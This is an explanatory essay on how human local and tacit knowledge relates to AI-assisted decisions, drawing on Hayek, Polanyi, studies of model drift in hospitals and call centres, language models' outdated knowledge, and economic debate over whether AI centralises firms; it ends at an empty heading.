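# Human judgement and local knowledge in AI-assisted decisions, and how to design AI that strengthens its users

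## Local knowledge, human review and augmentation: the basic ideas

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends a choice that a person may then accept, change or reject. Banks use it to decide on loans, and hospitals use it to read scans. Research draws on economics, psychology and computer science, and much of it concerns what the person adds. Sometimes the person supplies a decisive fact that the system lacked, and sometimes they only sign off on the recommendation.

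A program draws up next week's nursing shifts for a hospital ward. The roster satisfies all the program's rules about rest hours, minimum numbers and the mix of senior and junior staff. At the morning handover, the ward manager learns that a senior nurse's father is dying and that the nurse may have to leave at an hour's notice. The roster has that nurse as the only senior on Thursday night, working with a newly qualified nurse. The manager doubts that he is ready for a bad night, though she would struggle to say why. She moves both nurses to other shifts. Departing from a system's recommendation in this way is called an override.

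She may be right, but she may also have left Saturday short of staff, which the program would have caught. Her case raises two questions that recur throughout this subject: when should her judgement count against the program's output, and what kind of tool would make her better at running a ward, rather than faster at approving rosters?

### Hayek and the person on the spot

The classic argument for leaving a decision with someone like the ward manager comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that no single mind ever has all the information needed to make the best use of a society's resources. Separate people hold it in scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces. If one mind did have it all, he granted, finding the best use would be a matter of pure logic. Economists had already worked out mathematically that the rate at which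 any two resources can replace each other, at the margin, must be the same in every use.

Somebody still has to plan, and Hayek asked who should do it. He thought the answer depended on whether it is easier to bring all the scattered knowledge to a central authority or to give the individuals who hold it whatever extra information they need to fit their plans together.

Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", now often called local knowledge. He conceded that well-chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge, though choosing them is difficult. But a great deal of useful knowledge is local. A shipper, for example, earns a living by using tramp steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half-empty, and someone else knows of an idle machine, or of surplus stock that a firm could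 use when its supplies are interrupted. Practically everyone has some useful local knowledge that others lack, and others benefit from it only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively cooperates in it.

Hayek gave change as one reason not to send local knowledge to a central planner. He argued that economic problems arise only because things change, and that the planner's task would be much less formidable if a plan could hold for years. In a real business, managers make new arrangements every day in response to facts that nobody knew the day before. By the time a central board has collected all such facts, combined them and issued its orders, it may be too late to use them.

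Hayek also argued that a central authority has to work from statistics, and compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location, quality and other details, any of which may matter a good deal to a particular decision. A staffing table that lists five available senior nurses leaves out the fact about the dying father. Hayek concluded that the ultimate decisions must rest with whoever knows the circumstances directly, the "man on the spot".

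He immediately added that this solves only half the problem, a point that short summaries of the essay tend to omit. The man on the spot knows little beyond his own surroundings, but his decisions have to fit into a much larger pattern. In a market, prices carry the missing information. If a source of tin fails, the price rises and users economise on tin, and hardly any of them need to know what happened or where. A ward manager usually has no such price to watch, so she needs another way, such as a good roster program, to find out that her swap will take the last spare senior nurse from the ward next door.

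In 1945, Hayek was arguing against the central planning of a whole economy. Ludwig von Mises had claimed twenty-five years earlier that a complex society could not do without the price system. According to Hayek, even socialist economists such as Abba Lerner and Oskar Lange had since partly accepted this, although Lange still envisaged a Central Planning Board. Hayek also criticised economists, Joseph Schumpeter among them, for treating the facts of a problem as already known, when only the economist who had written down the problem knew them all.

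Hayek's argument is narrower than its reputation suggests. He compared places where a decision could be made, and favoured the person on the spot because of the facts that person holds, though they may still judge badly. The argument should be stronger where the facts change quickly and weaker where they are easier to send. There is disagreement, discussed in a later section, about whether AI that reads free text as well as tables removes the obstacle Hayek saw in statistics.

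### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The ward manager could not write down everything she knows, even if the hospital gave her all day to do it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person can use without being able to state it fully.

Riding a bicycle is the standard example. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gave the rule for staying upright: to correct a lean, the rider must steer towards it along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. People can ride well without knowing this rule, or while believing a wrong one, and memorising it will not stop a beginner from falling off. Polanyi explained that a skilled person attends *from* many small clues *to* the whole that they make up. For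 example, we can recognise a face among a million but usually cannot say by which features, and a pianist who starts to concentrate on his fingers can become unable to keep playing.

Polanyi also drew on an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not identify the syllables. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for years and then, by Polanyi's account, confirmed it in 1960. Polanyi treated the experiment as supporting evidence and based his case mainly on perception and skill.

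Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill without being able to put all of it into words. When medical students learn to read an X-ray of the lungs, the teacher supplies cases and corrections. The students have to discover by their own effort what the teacher could not tell them, and afterwards they cannot put it into words either.

This separates tacit knowledge from knowledge that is merely missing from the records. The news about the nurse's father takes one sentence to write. If it isn't in the roster program, that is because nobody has had the time to enter it, the nurse's permission, or a place on the form to put it. A better form would help with that, but it wouldn't capture the manager's impression of the newly qualified nurse, because the manager can't list the signs she is responding to.

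Machines can learn some tacit knowledge. The labour economist David Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, describes how older software required a programmer to spell out every step, so tasks that people could do but not explain stayed with people. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox. AI systems get round it by learning from examples, and Autor considers them remarkably good at acquiring tacit knowledge. Computers can now recognise faces, for instance, because there are enormous numbers of photographs to learn from. The ward manager's knowledge, however, is local as well as tacit. It comes from watching one young man at work for a few weeks, and a system has no comparable set of examples of him to learn from.

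### In the loop and on the loop

Organisations that want to keep using a person's knowledge usually give that person a role in the procedure. With a *human in the loop*, a person must take part in a decision before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. The simplest difference is what happens if the person does nothing. If the ward manager must approve each roster, no roster goes out until she does. If the program publishes rosters and fills gaps automatically while she supervises, its choice stands unless she steps in, so her knowledge about Thursday matters only if she notices the problem in time.

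Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, illustrate both arrangements with clinical trials. In their in-the-loop case, an AI system selects possible participants and a researcher checks the selection against each patient's general health, medical history and other medicines. In their on-the-loop case, a system processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes the ones it cannot handle to a person, such as those where it is unclear whether the reaction was serious. They recommend in-the-loop review for high and medium risks and on-the-loop supervision for low ones, and they accept that review takes time, which an emergency may not allow. They add the term *human in command* for ultimate authority over a system and its objectives. Their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the system's predictions, which looks much like a human in the loop. The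 term is more useful for the people who decide what the system is for.

Including a person in a decision procedure does not guarantee that they influence the result. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, makes this point. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it. The EDPS therefore reserves "effective" for oversight that has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm or making decisions fairer. By that standard, a hospital where a manager approves every roster would still need to know what effect her changes had before it could show that the review works.

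### Automation, augmentation and expertise

*Automation* does a task without the person's expertise, while *augmentation* makes that expertise more effective. This distinction is separate from the manager's place in the procedure. Autor illustrates it with London cab drivers and air traffic controllers. The drivers spend years memorising the city's streets, but navigation apps have automated that expertise and made it economically superfluous. Controllers also train for years, but radar, GPS and two-way radio created a new kind of expert work for them. Without those instruments, they could do little more than watch the sky.

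Many products both automate and augment. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) gives the example of a word processor, which lays out text and checks grammar automatically but leaves the writer a blank page for working out ideas. A roster program that automatically calculates rest hours could also augment the manager by showing her how each swap would affect the rest of the week.

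Autor defines expertise as the knowledge or competence that a particular task requires. He divides it into procedure, the practised sequence of steps, and expert judgement, which adapts those steps to cases that vary. This division explains why the same tool can help one person and endanger another. A pneumatic nail gun saves a roofer time but may impale a hobbyist. Autor imagines replacing his fuse box by following an online video, with no experience of electrical work. Partway through, he finds that his fuse box differs slightly from the one in the video. An electrician, for whom the video might have been ideal, would know which differences matter and could carry on. Autor risks a shock or a fire, because the video gave him the confidence to begin a job he lacks the expertise to finish safely. He expects AI guidance to work the same way in medicine. An experienced clinician might use it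 to master a new type of catheter, but an untrained person could follow the steps only until something unexpected happened.

Autor offers these examples as illustrations, but the fuse box adds something to Hayek's argument. Autor is the man on the spot, yet he cannot interpret the local facts in front of him. Being there gives a person access to the particular circumstances, but it takes expertise to see which of them should change the decision. The ward manager's override deserves weight because she has both access and expertise.

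Economists disagree about whether making expertise more valuable is the right aim. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects that this is not obviously desirable, because expertise owes part of its value to scarcity. The objection has some force against the definition, and Autor himself hoped in a 2024 essay that AI would make expert services cheaper by letting more people, including nurses, do work now reserved for an elite. The objection has less force against augmentation in the sense used here, because a tool can improve a ward manager's decisions whether or not it raises her pay.

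### What a language model learns in training and what it receives in use

Many roster programs are conventional scheduling software, but a growing share of workplace AI rests on language models, and the way developers make these models affects what local knowledge can reach them. In training, a model processes a vast body of text and repeatedly predicts the next fragment. An algorithm compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve later predictions. Further training on worked examples and scored answers turns this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. After the developers release the model, its weights do not change in ordinary use. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, an essay by Thinking Machines, a company that builds tools for customising models, describes AI of this kind as "trained in a handful of places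 and then frozen". Strauss (2026) argues in *Where Does Intelligence Reside?* that a language model's intelligence is centralised and inert in its weights, while the intelligence of a market, Hayek's subject, is dispersed and constantly updated.

A model with fixed weights can still use new facts if they are in its prompt. The prompt is the text the model receives with a request, and may include instructions, documents and the earlier part of a conversation. If the model has access to a search engine, a staff database or a message archive, it can retrieve information from them, and the results are added to the text it is working on. Some products also save notes from one session and insert them into the next. The industry calls all this material context, and Brookings' *Context-maxxing* (2026) counts users' domain knowledge and judgement as part of it. Changing the weights for a particular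 use requires further training, known as fine-tuning.

A roster assistant built on a language model could therefore take account of the dying father, if somebody had typed the news where the assistant would read it before drawing up the shifts. The manager could also type that the newly qualified nurse is not ready for Thursday night. But that would give the assistant her judgement without the signs she based it on, so it would have little basis for judging the next new nurse.

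## What a trained model does not know about a particular case

The roster program had no record of the dying father because nobody had entered the news, or of the manager's doubts because she could not put them into words. Knowledge can also be missing because it is too new, because people prefer to keep it to themselves, or because nobody has settled what the decision is meant to achieve. A more intelligent model would help with only some of these gaps, and hardly at all with the rest.

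### Five reasons why knowledge is missing

Much about a particular case is never recorded. Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026), in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, imagine a student who uses AI to assess a vaccination strategy. The analysis is logical and draws on global evidence, but it leaves out unreliable refrigeration, power cuts and public distrust, so the plan would almost certainly fail. A more intelligent model might identify the clinics' electricity supply as something to check, but it could not work out whether the supply is steady by reasoning alone if nobody had written that down.

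A milder version of the same problem arises when a fact is on record but hard to find. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 language models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, taken from census data, local news and local Reddit forums. The best model got 56.8% of the narrative questions right, and none reached 15.5% on the numerical ones. Web search improved the accuracy of Google's Gemini by 13.6% but reduced that of OpenAI's GPT models by 11.4%. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search better. A more capable model can get better at finding such facts, as long as the record exists.

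Tacit knowledge is harder to supply, and even a more capable model would need examples to learn it from. In principle, a system could learn the signs that a nurse isn't ready from thousands of recordings of newly qualified nurses on difficult night shifts, but hospitals don't make such recordings. The next section discusses how far employers can turn know-how into data.

Some facts arise after a model's training or its last data update. If a ward closes at six in the morning because of an infection, a model trained last year cannot deduce this, however intelligent it is. A live connection to the hospital's bed system would solve the problem at once, but a database that updates every midnight would leave the model wrong for the rest of the day.

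People may also have reasons to keep what they know to themselves. The senior nurse may not want an employer to know about a family illness, and a salesman may not say which customers are unhappy because knowing this makes him hard to replace. A more intelligent model might guess these things from patterns of absence or email, but staff who suspected this would probably become more guarded. It helps to give people a reason to share what they know, or at least to remove their reasons to fear sharing it.

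Finally, the goal may be local and still under discussion. Staff on a ward may disagree about whether the roster should keep the same nurses with the same patients or share weekend shifts equally, and some will discover what they prefer only when they see a roster they dislike. A good model could show them what they would give up with each option, but it couldn't look up the right answer because the staff haven't decided on one yet.

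### Thinking Machines' argument about knowledge

In an essay, Thinking Machines argues that people continuously produce knowledge as they work and revise it as they see the results. A chef working on a recipe, or a shopkeeper rearranging goods and prices, pursues several goals at once with know-how that outsiders cannot easily understand, and the restaurant next door has different goals and methods. According to the essay, central planning failed because of the nature of this knowledge, and more intelligent planners would have failed too. By the same reasoning, a company that trains one model centrally and then freezes it cannot gather what its users know.

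The essay allows two exceptions, chess and mathematics. The strongest chess engines learn purely by playing against themselves, and AI models are solving long-standing mathematical problems on their own. In both fields the goal is fixed and easy to state. The rules are universal and anyone can see the board, so nothing relevant is hidden. The company argues that intelligence is not enough in other fields, and that AI has to be "distributed" among the organisations that use it, with each adapting a model to its own knowledge as that knowledge changes.

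The essay's premises are plausible, but it doesn't support its conclusion well enough. Local, short-lived knowledge can still be recorded. A supermarket chain's central computer can track every branch's stock by the minute without a separate model for each. A centrally trained model can likewise receive local facts in its prompt. The essay replies that prompts change a model's surface behaviour but not its deeper habits. However, it reports no experiment to support this, and the point concerns users' values more than facts. The argument is strongest for tacit knowledge and unsettled goals, because no database holds what the model would need.

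The exceptions are also more common than they seem, because many jobs include tasks that, like chess, have a fixed goal and no hidden facts. For example, a program can check a roster against the rules on rest hours by itself, even though it cannot judge who is ready for the Thursday night shift.

Thinking Machines sells customisable models and acknowledges in the essay that it benefits when customers use their own particular advantages. The essay's main example from industry is Toyota, which brought expert craftsmen back onto its production line in 2014 to build up their skill and knowledge. Studies of models in use give a better idea of how much accuracy a centrally trained model loses under local conditions, which the Toyota anecdote does not show.

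### When the cases differ from the training data

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it now meets. Suppose a hospital uses a model to forecast how many emergency patients will need a bed. Write *x* for the recorded facts about a patient and *y* for whether the patient needs a bed. How often any combination of the two occurs depends on two quantities:

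P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

P(*x*) is the mix of patients, P(*y* | *x*) is the chance that a patient with facts *x* needs a bed, and either can change without the other.

Suppose a hospital receives 40 older and 60 younger patients each day, and 50% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones need a bed. A model that has learned these rates forecasts 32 beds. If the mix changes to 60 older and 40 younger patients, the model correctly forecasts 38, because the rates still hold. (A change in the mix makes the forecast less accurate when it brings in kinds of patient that were rare in the training data.) Now suppose the mix stays at the original 40 and 60, but the hospital opens a day clinic and only 30% of older patients need a bed. The true number falls to 24, while the model still forecasts 32. The patients' records look no different, but anyone who works at the hospital knows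 that the clinic has opened.

Statisticians usually use "covariate shift" or "covariate drift" for a change in the mix of cases, and "concept shift" or "concept drift" for a change in what the same facts imply. Some medical papers, however, use "concept drift" for any resulting loss of performance.

One well-known case of a model performing poorly at a new site involves sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a large supplier of patient-record software. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better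 than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of sepsis cases.

The new site explains only part of that gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team made the test harder by using a clinical definition and leaving out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the site matters. It pooled three studies of the same model and found an average AUC of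 0.65. In one of those studies, which covered nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Differences between research teams' methods can hardly explain such a wide range within one study.

Epic has since replaced the model with a version that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had done so. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model. This fits the case for local customisation, but Epic had also changed the type of model and fixed earlier faults, so it is unclear how much the local adjustment contributed. Even after the adjustment, the same score meant different things in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to act on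 scores of 14 or more, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta on scores of 37 or more.

A model can also get worse over time in the place where it was trained. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency patients who came to one Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Its AUC did not fall, averaging 0.875 compared with 0.860 in training, but its average error in forecasting daily bed needs rose from 0.04 beds to 7.42.

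Both results can be true because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If every predicted probability is slightly too high, the ranking stays the same but their sum is wrong, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would miss the error. The hospital saw about 208 patients a day in those years, so an average error of 3.6 percentage points would put the forecast off by seven beds.

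The mix of complaints that brought people in had changed a good deal, and the worst quarter coincided with the region's first large wave of COVID-19. The study does not establish how much of the error came from the new mix of complaints and how much from a change in what the same facts implied. Retraining every three or six months reduced the error to between 4 and 4.5 beds, but it still grew over the years. The researchers suggest this was partly because each retraining used all the earlier data, which gave recent changes little weight.

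Other medical models show a similar pattern. *Validation is not enough* (2026) reports that in several clinical systems the predicted probabilities drifted from the true rates, though the models still ranked patients by risk acceptably well. The drift was linked more closely to changes in how staff and computers produced the data, such as missing or late entries, than to changes in the patients. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) found that three models of surgical outcomes all deteriorated over ten years. Repeated updates restored the readmission model's original accuracy, but not that of the models for death and pneumonia.

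A call centre provides the clearest example of the same facts coming to predict a different outcome. In *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center*, Al-Shakhshir, Kier and colleagues (2026) used about a million calls to Emory Healthcare to predict which callers would hang up before anyone answered. During 2023, managers merged specialist queues, trained staff to cover for each other and changed the workflow. Models trained on earlier months, using only the time of the call and the type of help requested, scored an AUC of between 0.32 and 0.38 after the change, which is worse than chance. Callers they ranked as more likely to hang up were now generally less likely to do so. A change in the mix of calls alone would be unlikely to reverse the ranking, so the risk for a given kind of call, such as one to radiology on a Monday morning, had probably changed. Any supervisor there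 could have told the modellers about the reorganisation, which was not among the models' inputs.

### Outdated knowledge in language models

Language models have a related problem with facts that changed after their training, or shortly before it. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues warn in *LLMLagBench* (2025) that if users don't know or ignore a model's training cutoff, the model may mix outdated facts into otherwise sound reasoning.

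In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 medical questions on which systematic reviews had changed their conclusion. In 2011, reviewers thought there was too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help a little. Eight language models gave the outdated answer between 32% and 41% of the time. The models had three answers to choose from, so random guessing would pick the outdated one a third of the time. However, six of the eight matched the old conclusions slightly better than the new ones.

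Most of the newer reviews were published before the models' training data ended, so the cutoff explains little of this. The researchers found that older reviews appeared more often than recent ones in one model's public training data, having had longer to spread across the web. A newer model trained on the same kind of text could therefore repeat an old conclusion even if its training data also included the correction.

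Users cannot rely on a model's answers to sound unsure when its information is old. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to detect which facts had changed since a model was trained, using six small, openly available models and 3,511 questions about facts such as who coaches a football team or governs a state. Standard methods based on the model's uncertainty did barely better than chance, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.57. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity, trained on examples of changed facts, reached 0.83 to 0.95. The internal activity therefore contains some useful information about which facts have changed, but people who see only the model's answers cannot use it. The newest of these models had a training cutoff of June 2024, and the result may not carry over to much larger ones.

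Giving a model current text makes its answers much more accurate, but also makes them depend on that text. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked six models about events after their training cutoffs. The models answered between 1.3% and 10% of questions correctly without a source, and between 72% and 87% with a short passage containing the right answer. When the passage contained a planted false answer instead, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, accepted it 92% of the time for these new events, compared with 43% for events from before its cutoff, for which it often already had the right answer.

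Telling the models to check the passage first did not work well. GPT-5.1 still accepted almost as many false answers about new events. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of accepting false answers fell from 72% to 61%, but its rate of correct answers when the passage was true also fell, from 72% to 56%. If a roster assistant reads a mistaken message that a nurse is back from leave, it may have nothing to check the message against, whereas the manager who spoke to the nurse that morning can compare it with what the nurse said.

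### People's knowledge is partial too

Local knowledge can be outdated or mistaken, so it doesn't follow that the person on the spot usually knows better. The ward manager may have formed her view of the new nurse on one bad night a month ago, and he may have improved since on shifts she didn't work. She may also mistake a quiet manner for a lack of ability. A system connected to the whole hospital might have a record of him coping well on another ward last week. Hayek conceded that the man on the spot can lack relevant information held elsewhere.

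The same studies that document failures also show what a system can detect when it has current data. In the call centre, models trained before the reorganisation did much better once Al-Shakhshir and colleagues gave them recent queue times and staffing levels, reaching an AUC of 0.715 on calls from 2024. No supervisor had to explain what had changed, because the effects showed up in the queues, and no supervisor could track every queue at once.

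Sepsis allows a more direct comparison between models and people. For the cases that Epic's newer model caught, Wong and colleagues found that its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians had recognised the illness, depending on the health system. This lead is valuable because early treatment saves lives. However, the researchers dated recognition from the first order for antibiotics or certain tests, so a nurse who was already worried but had ordered nothing counted as unaware. In addition, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at the threshold used did not have sepsis, so staff had to work out which alerts to act on.

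The model was also of no use in a patient's first hour if no blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its scores in that situation because they vary too much. The analysis excluded the sepsis cases that fell into this gap, which made up between 10% and 30% of cases depending on the site. During that hour, the clinician at the bedside has more information than the model.

The objection is therefore strong for facts that reach a computer quickly, because a connected system will often have more current information than any one person, but much weaker for facts that reach no computer at all. The table below sorts facts by whether they reach a computer and how fast they change. Knowledge that people withhold belongs in the bottom row, since the system has no record of it. The table leaves out unsettled goals, because those are for the people involved to decide. The entries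 are predictions about who is likely to have the relevant facts, and a person who has them may still use them badly.

| | Changes slowly | Changes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded** | Rest-hour rules, established drug doses. Human judgement should matter least, apart from catching an outdated answer. | Queue lengths, blood results, today's absences. A connected system should usually do better; without a live connection, people should. |
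| **Not recorded** | Which surgeon's operations always overrun, how a colleague copes under pressure. Human judgement matters, though a system could learn some of this if someone recorded enough examples. | A nurse's family emergency this morning, a patient who suddenly looks worse. Human judgement should matter most. |

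## Whether AI can gather local knowledge at the centre

Technology partly determines which facts are on record. Once, only a café manager had a sense of what her neighbourhood likes to eat, but a chain that logs every sale can now recover some of that knowledge. If AI lets companies record much more of what their staff know, the companies have less reason to leave decisions to local staff. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that this will happen if AI becomes able to do all the cognitive work people do.

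### A head office and two cafés

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. In one of their examples, a café franchise, each café is a physical asset, a manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood is an "information asset", and a café is worth nothing to anyone who lacks the knowledge that goes with it.

The model belongs to the property-rights theory of the firm, developed by the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore. No contract can cover every situation, so the owner of an asset decides what happens to it in the situations left out. A contract also cannot specify how hard a manager should work at learning local tastes. She will do it only as far as it pays her, and it pays her more if she has a fallback in case talks with headquarters fail. In the model, the three parties first agree who owns the cafés. Each then invests effort at their own cost, and then they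 run the business together and divide the proceeds.

They divide the proceeds by the Shapley value. Each party's share is the average amount it would add by joining the business, taken over every order in which the three could join one at a time. The two managers cannot work together without headquarters, so in the half of the orders where a manager joins before headquarters, she works alone. In a sixth of the orders she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the remaining third she joins last.

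Suppose, for illustration, that one more hour a week spent learning local tastes adds £60 when the manager and headquarters run her café together, but only £12 when she runs it alone, without the chain's brand and suppliers. The fraction she achieves alone, α, is then 0.2. The hour also adds something when all three work together, but that amount is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison.

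In the first case, a manager's knowledge cannot be transferred. If she owns her café, the hour earns her a sixth of £60 plus half of £12, or £16. If headquarters owns it, she has nothing to fall back on and earns only £10. Owning the cafés gives headquarters no extra incentive, because they are useless to it without the managers' knowledge. All three parties tend to invest too little, since each bears the full burden of their effort but keeps only part of the benefit. Giving the cafés to the managers increases their effort without reducing anyone else's, so the whole business is worth more.

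Now suppose that AI can copy the knowledge. Headquarters can then own both cafés along with the knowledge that makes them useful, and it can gain from running them jointly, for instance by coordinating menus and supplies. Write *V* for the £60 and λ for the factor by which joint direction multiplies it. The hour earns the manager λ*V*/6 if headquarters owns everything, and *V*/6 + α*V*/2 if she owns her café and the knowledge. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

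λ > 1 + 3α

With α at 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. If λ is 2, the hour earns her £20 under central ownership and £16 under her own. If λ is 1.5, it earns her only £15 under central ownership. Central ownership might still be better overall then, because headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés. A λ above the threshold is therefore sufficient for central ownership to be better, but not necessary.

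Copying the knowledge removes the reason the managers had to own the cafés. Who should own them then depends on how much the business gains from coordination.

In the model, the three parties always cooperate in the end, so under either form of ownership they use whatever knowledge exists. Ownership affects only how much knowledge people bother to acquire. Hayek's complaint was different: local facts don't reach a planner, or reach him too late. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present their result as a formal version of his intuition, but it captures the incentive to acquire knowledge better than the difficulty of passing it on.

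### What powerful AI would change

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways AI makes knowledge transferable. It makes written records easier to search and use, including old paper ones. It picks up know-how from data on people at work, such as transcripts of customer-support conversations. It also finds patterns that no person could have listed, for example in card fraud. In Hayek's day a local shopkeeper might have known best about surplus stock, or about one customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that Walmart's analysts, working from detailed sales data at headquarters, can now have the advantage.

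The ice cream example is persuasive for facts that the till records (the "recorded" row of the table above). It is less persuasive for tacit knowledge, because a record of what a customer bought does not show what the shopkeeper noticed about her.

Central control also requires someone to process all this information. Suppose a chain has *N* cafés and headquarters can handle only *K* of them at a time. If all the managers are alike, the condition becomes

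λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle ten of them needs λ to exceed 12. The threshold falls to 2.4 if it can handle 50 and to 1.2 if it can handle them all. The first figure is so high partly because, under the formula, a manager gains nothing from working with headquarters when headquarters cannot process her café. In practice, headquarters could leave her to do the job herself. Still, the threshold clearly falls as capacity grows, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect *K* to rise, since models can already take in hundreds of pages at once and look up further facts as they need them.

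They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. Their most direct evidence dates from the 1980s, when Mrs. Fields Cookies installed software that set when each shop should mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked and how much.

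They also cite figures showing that US retailing has become more concentrated. The four largest firms' share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. The share of retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Other research they cite finds that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

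These figures fit the predictions but only weakly support them. Almost all of the change came before modern AI, and mergers or cheap imports could also have helped large chains. A large firm can leave many decisions to its branches, so its size is weak evidence of who makes them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends need not continue as AI becomes more powerful.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list conditions that favour local decisions. Some information is hard to record, such as a customer's tone of voice, and systems trained on past data handle rare cases badly. Sometimes there is no time to consult the centre. A rover on Mars, for example, has to act on its own because signals take minutes to arrive. Laws on privacy, competition and professional licensing can prevent decisions from being centralised, and people may want a human judge to pass sentence. They expect the technical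 obstacles to affect a shrinking share of the economy. This follows largely from their premise that AI can do all human cognitive work, since such AI would by definition have overcome most of those obstacles. The obstacles matter much more for the AI that companies use now.

### Goldfarb's reply

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the chapter, Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise power but argues that it could also decentralise it. A franchise's headquarters has plenty of tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions are already written down in the franchise manual. AI could therefore move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. A restaurant owner could forecast demand and analyse customers in ways that used to require a large company's resources, and might then no longer need the franchise.

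In the café example, this is a rise in α. Suppose AI tools let the manager achieve 60% alone instead of 20%. Owning her café now earns her £10 plus half of £36, or £28, for the extra hour, while central ownership with λ at 2 still earns her £20. The threshold for λ has risen from 1.6 to 2.8. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI improves coordination more than it improves what people can achieve alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge could also move outwards from headquarters, but think coordination will usually matter more where decisions depend heavily on each other.

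Goldfarb reasonably adds that coordination does not require a single owner. Shopify and Amazon's marketplace provide payments and logistics to millions of small sellers who run their own businesses. However, a marketplace that sets fees and ranks search results still makes some important decisions for its sellers.

In slides for a September 2025 workshop, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson answered "Maybe" to the suggestion that AI might empower the periphery as much as the centre, but cited emerging evidence that single AI agents beat complex set-ups of several agents. This is a weak answer because the studies compared ways of arranging software to solve a task, and a café owner with a good forecasting tool is in a very different position from one component of such a system.

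Goldfarb's case depends on wide access to AI. He points out that 40% of US adults aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024, and that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why more powerful AI should spread less widely. More recent figures are mixed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), based on a US Census survey, reports that workers can use AI even where their firm has not adopted it. But only 18% of firms were using AI around the end of 2025, and Bonney and colleagues found that use was concentrated in large firms. Use also differs by rank within firms. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, which analysed surveys of more than 30,000 US employees, Makridis found that just over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently by early 2026, compared with just over 20% of staff who manage nobody.

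He does not assume that decentralisation would be good. Tools that let a small business compete with a chain could also let a small group mount a cyberattack.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

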